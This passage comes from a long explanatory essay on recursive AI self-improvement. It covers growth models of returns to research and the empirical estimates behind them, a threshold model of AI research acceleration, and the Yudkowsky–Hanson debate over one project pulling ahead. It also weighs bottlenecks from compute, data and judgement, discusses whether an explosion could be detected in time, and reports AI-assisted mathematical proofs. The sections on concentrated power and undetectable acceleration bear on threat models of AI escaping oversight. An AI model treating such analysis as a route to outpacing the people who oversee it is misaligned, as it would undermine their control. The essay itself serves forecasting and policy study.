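growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

Economists call the ratio r = λ ÷ β the returns to research. The growth rate rises with A if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. After one doubling, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.71, for a net increase of 7 per cent. Each doubling therefore takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first (1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + ...).

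If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8. The workforce still multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but the harder ideas now multiply it by 0.59. Each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit.

| Rise in efficiency | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About 1,000 times | 7.5 | 10 | 17 |
| About a million times | 11 | 20 | 64 |
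| About a billion times | 13 | 30 | 197 |
| Infinite | 15 | Never | Never |

Growth can't actually reach infinity. If the first doubling took a month, the hundredth would take about 46 minutes, and efficiency would by then have risen by a factor of 10^30. Fixed hardware can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing this kind of growth in AI, in 1985. They point out that in finite natural systems something usually slows the growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve.

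Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If software could learn as efficiently as a brain, that alone would be a hundredfold improvement.

Only r determines whether growth accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly it accelerates. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is still 1.2, but the total time falls from 15 times the length of the first doubling to about 9 times. AI software can also improve greatly while progress slows. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. The software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year.

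### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over any research. If efficiency A is growing at a steady rate, then E^λ must be growing at the same rate as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort E. A field whose efficiency doubles every year while its effort doubles every two years has an r of 2.

| Field | Estimate of r | Measure of effort |
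|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | People publishing papers |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | People publishing papers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | People publishing papers |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | People publishing papers |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | US programming jobs and computer science degrees |

Epoch AI made the first five estimates and trusts the one for chess most. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measure how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent increases in computing time. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is quite possible. For each of the next four fields, Epoch AI had only one data point, an average rate of progress over several years. All four central estimates are above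 1, but none by a statistically significant amount. For vision, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

The last estimate, from Forethought, is weaker still. It divides the typical yearly gain in algorithms, 28 per cent, by the growth in the number of programmers and graduates, about 7 per cent, though most of these people never worked on algorithms.

The model and the data also involve different kinds of efficiency. The model uses reductions in the compute needed to *run* AI software, because these allow more AI researchers to run on the same computers. The vision estimate measures reductions in the compute needed to *train* a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures reductions in the data a system needed. Forethought replies that in vision, the compute needed for training and running fell at almost the same rate, halving every 16 and 15 months respectively.

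Eth and Davidson then adjust the historical figures. They argue that r could be up to twice as high because scaffolds and other improvements multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps twice as high again because efficiency figures miss new capabilities. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But computers were getting faster throughout that period, which may have made new algorithms easier to find. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

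These adjustments rest mostly on judgement, and they matter more than the data. If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last when r is 0.5, but 0.71 times as long when r is 2. This range leaves open whether progress would speed up or fade. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill likewise find the evidence for r above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain. They think targeted experiments would settle more than further work on old data.

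Economists led by Nicholas Bloom put r at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. Software research seems to have much higher returns than research in general, but they may still be too low to make it self-sustaining.

### When AI does only part of the research

The basic model assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for people still doing some of it. Their September 2026 paper gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, the kind that needs no growth in outside inputs. The condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three of them:

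returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

The returns to research are the same r as before. The other two together measure how much research effort rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. In the basic model effort rises by 1 per cent, so r only has to exceed 1. If effort rises by only half a per cent, r has to exceed 2.

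They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index like the one METR used at Anthropic. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and computing power for experiments have each been tripling roughly every year. In past models, each extra point on the index has required roughly 15 per cent more computing power or efficiency, so each point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive to keep the loop going. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

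The actual gain appears to be smaller than 15 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

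Even 9 per cent is probably too high, because such self-reports are unreliable and research also needs experiments. In Cotra's simple model, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, which works out to about 4 per cent per point.

However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the last eight had then tripled their productivity, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the average over the last eight would be about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

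The result also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate, covering the whole process of building a model, that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. With the same growth in effort, r would be 2.1 and the required gain would fall to 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent estimate. But effort may also have grown faster, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and "meant to be a first draft", and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

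A loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent a point, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.6. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then leads to enough extra research for another 0.6 per cent, then another 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 per cent. If people kept adding researchers and computers at a steady rate, progress would eventually settle at about 2.5 times its pace without the loop. The roughly twofold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade without outside help.

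Money can provide some of that help. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI again. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the total, so a research loop of 0.6 and economic loops of 0.5 would pass the threshold together, although each falls short alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition for the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. The infinity is literal, as in the basic model, so the simulation is better evidence that the loops reinforce each other than of what will happen within six years.

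### The threshold might be hard to see

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each case causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for AI research:

R = χ × a ÷ σ.

Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is how much harder that gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make research 20 per cent more productive, half of the benefit survives, and the next gain is 8 per cent harder to find. R is then 0.5 × 20 ÷ 8, or 1.25. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next when R is above 1, as in this example, and die away when it is below 1.

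In the basic model, where AI does all the research and no benefit is lost, λ takes the place of χ × a, and β takes the place of σ. R is then simply r. Burtsev adds a delay, τ, for the time it takes an improvement to come back as a better research system. Just above the threshold, the effect of a small improvement grows each year by a proportion of about

h × (R − 1) ÷ (1 + h × R × τ),

where h is the yearly rate at which research is getting harder. With h at 0.5, R at 1.1 and a delay of six months, this is 4 per cent a year, which the ordinary differences between one model and the next would easily hide. In the case with r at 1.2, a first doubling of 12 months would give way to a second of just over 11.

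So AI research could cross the threshold before anyone sees it accelerate. Extra money and computers can also speed up progress without changing R, so a chart of benchmark scores can't show whether research has crossed the threshold. Burtsev would instead measure whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next, which is close to Sunehag's test for recursive gain. The argument is a good reason to distrust such charts, but it isn't evidence that anybody has crossed the threshold, since nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ directly.

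To show what different values would mean, Burtsev assumes a fixed upper limit on capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly competent AI, is halfway to that limit, and superintelligence is at 80 per cent. Burtsev also assumes that AGI would take 24 years without any feedback, a figure chosen to fit surveys of experts.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Highest R reached | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
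|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The years illustrate the pattern and are not forecasts. With *a* at 3, R barely passes 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, yet the wait for AGI falls by almost half. Nothing sudden happens when R crosses 1. R eventually falls in every scenario because ideas become very hard to find near the limit, although a new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another burst.

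### Could one project pull far ahead?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on their shared blog whether a self-improving AI could outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single project might do so within weeks or even hours. He argued that a self-reinforcing process should either die out or accelerate out of control, because anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. His favourite comparison was Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, where physicists added uranium layer by layer with little effect until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split.

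Hanson also expected enormous acceleration. He wrote that year that machine intelligence might cut the time the world economy takes to double from 15 years to between a week and a month. But he expected the gains to be widely shared. Farming and industry each made growth much faster, and both spread through trade and copying before any one village or factory could take over the world. He thought progress in AI would also consist of many small advances, most of which any single project would have to get from other people.

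The growth models only partly support Yudkowsky's claim that the process must die out or run away. Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, but the time needed for the first thousandfold gain differs only by a factor of about two between an r of 1.2 and an r of 0.8. A process could therefore stay between these outcomes for a long time. Forethought suggests that people could also keep it there by putting up barriers when progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow, as many governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

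The models support Yudkowsky more strongly on the value of a head start. The last two columns show how many times as efficient the leader's software is as a rival's, assuming the rival follows the same path six months behind and the leader's first doubling takes six months.

| Leader's progress | Lead if r = 1.2 | Lead if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.9 times | 2.2 times |
| After 10 doublings | 3.5 times | 1.3 times |
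| After 20 doublings | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| After 30 doublings | 73 times | 1.03 times |

A six-month lead over a rival becomes more and more valuable if growth accelerates, but the rival nearly catches up if growth fades. The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on which feedback loop is running. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion that also needed better chips and more factories would involve many industries and countries, which is closer to what Hanson described.

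The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, which Hanson disputed. Burtsev's model can represent his position. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 alone, and each gains 0.3 from the other's advances. Their combined number is 1.1, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone.

Burtsev compares closed laboratories with an open network whose members are each below the threshold but share their advances. Even with 20 per cent less research effort, the open network gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose the amount of sharing, so the result shows only that Hanson's picture is coherent. It also means that keeping any one company below the threshold would not be enough to stop the industry as a whole from accelerating.

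How much AI companies learn from one another therefore matters as much to this dispute as r does, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings suggest that the company thinks its advances would help rivals, as Hanson would expect, and that it can keep at least some of them to itself.

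## What could hold self-improvement back?

A shortage of computing power is the factor most likely to slow self-improvement, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas and better software doesn't produce more chips. Shortages of data and good judgement could also slow it, as could the growing complexity of AI systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the interviews and data in five. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Nobody has measured any of these limits well, and there is a serious counterargument to each.

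### Computing power

A fixed stock of chips could hold self-improvement back if thinking and experiments are what economists call complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. A million AI researchers would then soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments, just as a bakery with one oven can't bake much more bread by hiring a hundred bakers. If thinking and experiments are instead substitutes, like butter and margarine, plenty of thinking could make up for a lack of experiments.

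The usual formula for combining two such inputs is

research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the computing power available for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, γ is 0.5, and AI then multiplies the labour while the computing stays the same.

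| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 (the dividing line) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs should use 2^σ times as much computing per employee. σ can therefore be inferred from how much computing per employee changes when relative prices change.

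They got two opposite answers. When they measured computing in raw operations, σ was 2.58, so the inputs looked like strong substitutes. When they counted *frontier experiments*, meaning experiments near the size of the company's largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make the inputs perfect complements.

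The answers differ because raw computing became much cheaper over the decade, while frontier experiments became more expensive as the largest models grew rapidly. Wages made up a shrinking share of research costs over the same period. If the input is raw computing, companies were shifting their spending from researchers to computing as it got cheaper, as they would if the two were substitutes. But if the input is frontier experiments, companies were spending more on them even as they got more expensive, because people couldn't replace them.

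The second version seems closer to how research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and no figures for how much computing most of the companies used for research. They applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a press report that OpenAI used a third as much computing for research as for training in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although it is one of the two inputs the model is meant to compare. The ratio may also be far off. A later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cites a newer estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. The paper calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive.

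Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, extra AI labour can't cause an explosion unless each advance also makes the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. An explosion would be much less likely even if σ were 1. For that case, Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing about two thirds of the weight. Extra AI researchers then act only through the remaining third, which cuts the returns to research about threefold. Their central estimates of those returns for three fields of AI would fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress would fade. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that without this cut or any other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about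 a year and a half.

A limit of this kind can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case of mild complements (σ of about 0.83) in which an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeds up software progress by at most about 30 times. A year's progress would then take 12 days, and few people outside the laboratory would notice the difference between this and progress that accelerates without limit.

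### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Even if the supply of chips is fixed, better software lets a laboratory do more with them. If an algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality.

This works only if experiments on older models remain informative. The same algorithm lets the laboratory train a better frontier model, and an experiment at the new frontier uses as many chips as one at the old frontier. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this exactly cancels the gain. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accept this point and call the evidence on computing mixed.

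Better extrapolation is a more promising way out. A laboratory with enough computing for one full-size experiment could instead run a thousand at a thousandth of the size, if it could predict the full-size result from the small ones. Researchers already do this to some extent, and AI researchers might learn to do it better. Whitfill and Wu's model holds this skill constant. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate.

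The history is not very encouraging. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency.

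Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping unless training compute also grows. Let capability be T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also point out that the rapid growth of compute may have led researchers to find algorithms that suit large scales. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have had more reason to look for improvements that don't need extra compute, though nobody knows how many they would have found.

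Training time could also slow self-improvement. A frontier run can last three months or more, so a laboratory that needed a new run that long for every generation would get at most four generations a year. It could shorten the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same level sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either would help.

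### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and better AI doesn't make people write faster. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. One of the interviewed researchers, who saw no other obvious limit, said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

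A model can write training data for its successor, but this can make the successor worse. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's output concerns some rare subject, and its successor learns only from 100 samples of the model's output. There is a 37 per cent chance that the subject appears in none of them, in which case the successor learns nothing about it. Later models in the line won't learn about it either, unless someone adds it back from outside. Common mistakes, however, appear in the samples about as often as the model makes them, and the successor learns them as facts. Real training sets are vastly larger, which slows the loss, but the number of rare subjects that can be lost is also vastly larger.

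Self-training works better when something outside the model checks its answers. Suppose a model solves a type of mathematics problem one time in five. If it writes ten attempts at each problem and its successor learns from all of them, four fifths of what the successor learns from is wrong. If a proof checker removes the wrong attempts, only correct ones remain, and about 89 per cent of the problems have at least one. The successor can then learn to solve reliably what the first model solved only occasionally. This is largely why self-training works in code and mathematics, as Chen and colleagues found, and degrades where nobody can check the answers.

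The check adds information that the model didn't have, so the data can be better than the model that produced them. But a problem that the model never solves gives the successor nothing to learn from, and a checker that accepts any correct proof won't stop the successor from forgetting every method except the most common one. Keeping the original human data in the mix guards against this. A weak evaluator gives less protection, because the successor also learns the errors that the evaluator misses.

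AI research can generate its own data more easily than most fields, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. AI can also build the environments in which agents train. An employee of a leading AI company told a workshop in July 2025 that he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new ones, far more than he could have built himself. A lack of data therefore seems likely to slow AI research less than a lack of computing power. Genewein and colleagues still think self-improvement could fizzle out quite quickly if people can't scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough at the required quality.

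### Judgement

One possible limit is the difficulty of deciding which problems are worth a month of a laboratory's computing. One doctoral student interviewed argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Machine-learning models tend to reproduce what is typical in their data, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the exceptional ideas in advance. Two other interviewees thought producing ideas was the easy part and the bottleneck was telling the good ones from the bad.

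A self-improvement loop that improves only some of the work produces gains that eventually run out, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". The limit follows from Amdahl's law. If AI agents can reduce only half the cost of training a model, because the other half depends on a new idea about how models should learn, training can never become more than twice as efficient.

AI systems do have some ability to choose research, however. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, found that a model chose experiments more efficiently than the recruited experts. Chan and colleagues cite work in which models predicted better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. They also cite an automated system that chose a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards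 than the conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Most of these tests concern which experiment will work, and somebody can check that within days or weeks. It may take years to learn whether a problem was worth solving, so a model gets very little training in judging this. People get little training in it too, and a machine may not need to be good at it to outdo them. If experiments were cheap enough, a laboratory could try a hundred mediocre directions on the budget for one good one. Its progress would then be limited by computing power rather than judgement.

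### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, doubts that removing any one bottleneck would be enough. His essay *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development. But he argues that recursive self-improvement also requires that the loop be closed, that each round bring larger gains than the last, and that nothing be lost to friction. He expects friction to break all three conditions, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

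Some of the friction arises because agents can optimise only narrow targets. An agent can lower one measure of error, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and people do not always find a model with a lower error more useful. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, which was supposed to design neural networks automatically but never changed his job.

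Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert thinks leaving the choice of tasks to another model doesn't solve this, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people decide who gets computing power. A company may let agents spend up to a million dollars a day on local improvements, but is unlikely to give them billions to run experiments from start to finish.

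These arguments rest on the idea, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As evidence, Lambert quotes the claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence because patent counts don't measure how valuable the patents were. The complexity brake would also slow progress only if progress depended on understanding, but AI laboratories have improved their models for years without being able to interpret the weights.

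The argument about agents has held up less well than the one about narrow goals. Anthropic's team of Claude agents did far better than two researchers in its supervision experiment, so agents can work usefully in parallel on a problem with a clear score. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is the kind of loss Lambert describes. He also doubted that the models' gains would bring the new paradigms AI needs. OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof that October shows that AI can produce new ideas in mathematics, where a proof establishes that a result is correct, but it is not yet evidence about new paradigms in AI. The twofold speed-up METR measured at Anthropic fits Lambert's view and the opposite one equally well, because he expected a large boost in 2026 and only denied that it would compound.

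### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a more general case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that no brain is intelligent on its own. An octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Children who grow up without human culture never develop normal human abilities. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". A better brain in the same environment would therefore achieve little more.

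Yudkowsky answered Chollet in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that every intelligence is specialised, but pointed out that some specialities are much broader than others. Human intelligence, for example, is broad enough to let people work on the Moon, which octopuses can't do. He also compared ways of predicting coin flips. A rule that always gives a coin a 73 per cent chance of landing heads works only for coins with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2), soon closely estimates the bias of any coin. A person can also spot a repeating pattern that Laplace's rule would miss, such as one head followed by two tails.

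Yudkowsky answered the point about culture with the example of Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents. AlphaGo Zero had neither, yet it surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself.

Later events support Chollet more than that example suggests, and he was largely right that intelligence draws on things outside the brain. The systems that became broadly useful were language models, which learned from an enormous store of human writing instead of starting from scratch. The code around a model matters too, since the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled an agent's score by changing only that code. But Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow, because the environment limits an inventor only if the inventor can't change it. A machine can absorb much of written human culture in one training run and rewrite its own tools within hours.

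Chollet's other argument is that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for further discovery. If self-improvement caused explosive progress, science should have shown it. He held that science has instead needed exponentially more effort to sustain linear progress, and Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expected AI to advance linearly too.

Economists have found that fields from computer hardware to agriculture and drug development do need far more researchers than they used to for the same rate of progress. But whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. On the benchmark index that Cunningham and colleagues use, AI has needed exponentially more computing for a steady rise in points, as Chollet would predict. However, the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially. Chan and colleagues report that this length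 doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three since 2024.

Scientific discoveries also feed back into research less strongly than advances in AI do. A discovery in chemistry doesn't create more chemists. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while Chan and colleagues estimate that a fully automated AI workforce could grow that much in months or years through better software alone. Chollet's history shows that research gets harder, which the growth equation already includes, but it can't show what happens when research produces AI systems that do further research.

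### Will anyone know in time?

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss how far automation might go. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how research works.

| Picture | What happens as AI takes over more tasks | How it ends |
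|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each boost to productivity helps to overcome the next obstacle | Research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but the results don't sustain further gains | Capabilities level off early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation | People set a manageable pace |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, with people still central |

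All four pictures begin with AI doing a growing share of the work, so it is hard to tell them apart from early data. Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. When AI automates another task, people who expect fast progress can take it as a sign that rapid progress will continue, while skeptics can reply that the easy tasks were automated first. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion, or rule one out, before it happens.

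They suggest tracking AI's progress from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting a research strategy. But evidence about the last stages may not appear until shortly before full automation. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the last two. *TasteVal* has since covered part of the third stage, having ideas, and models reached that part quickly, which slightly supports those who expected fast progress.

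Companies could produce evidence that shows which picture is right, if they were willing. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would measure σ directly. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, or with twice the computing power.

Until somebody runs such a test, we have to rely on expert opinion, which divides partly by employer. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 21 of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly addressed whether there is a continuous path to automating AI research. Twelve of them expected scaling to continue until AI matches human AI researchers. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen earlier objections fail firsthand,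 but they also chose to work at these companies, which benefit from optimism.

The 12 out of 21 figure comes from a selected group, so it does not measure opinion across the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, looked for those who had already thought about the subject, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The figure also covers only whether AI will match human researchers, not what would happen afterwards. In 16 of the 25 interviews, the researcher doubted that technical constraints would allow explosive growth, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

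## Would skill at AI research carry over to other inventions?

Skill at AI research would probably carry over well to fields where a computer can check an attempt, such as mathematics and software. It would help much less where each check takes years, or where people disagree about what counts as success. Premise 7 of the argument for self-improvement is that the skill carries over to every field. Nobody can test that directly yet, because no machine has mastered AI research. The evidence comes from general-purpose models, which companies train on many subjects at once, so it doesn't show how much of a model's skill in other fields came from AI research.

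AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is the best precedent for Socher's plan to move from AI research to the other sciences. By 2020 it could often quickly determine shapes that had taken biologists months to work out in the laboratory. AI researchers built it, so their skill carried over. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, and few fields have a collection like that.

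Fields also differ in how an inventor finds out whether something works. The waiting times below are rough.

| Field | How people check an attempt | Usual wait | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Minutes to a day | Whether the result matters |
| Software | Tests and timing runs | Seconds to days | Faults that no test covers |
| Simulated engineering | A simulator, then a prototype | Hours to months | Anything the simulator leaves out |
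| Laboratory science | Physical measurements | Days to months | Effects that appear only outside the laboratory |
| Medicine | Trials on patients | Years | Rare or late harms |
| Institutions | Use by a real society | Years to decades | Other causes of the same outcome |

### Mathematics and algorithms

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper.

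The community that maintains Lean certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly the vetted statement. Several independent proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that are formally proven never to accept a false proof. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before anyone understood the argument, which is impossible in almost any other field.

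Alpöge contributed a great deal. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he steered Claude towards an analogy with an easier setting. Claude supplied much of the technical argument, some of it in areas that Alpöge had not mastered. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done it alone. An earlier attempt gives this view some support. When a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, it failed, though Anthropic reports that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. But the model may have improved between the two attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate what Alpöge added.

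Other results needed much less guidance. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the release came from single prompts. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, couldn't read the paper without AI help. An internal OpenAI model also settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second Millennium Prize Problem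 anyone had solved.

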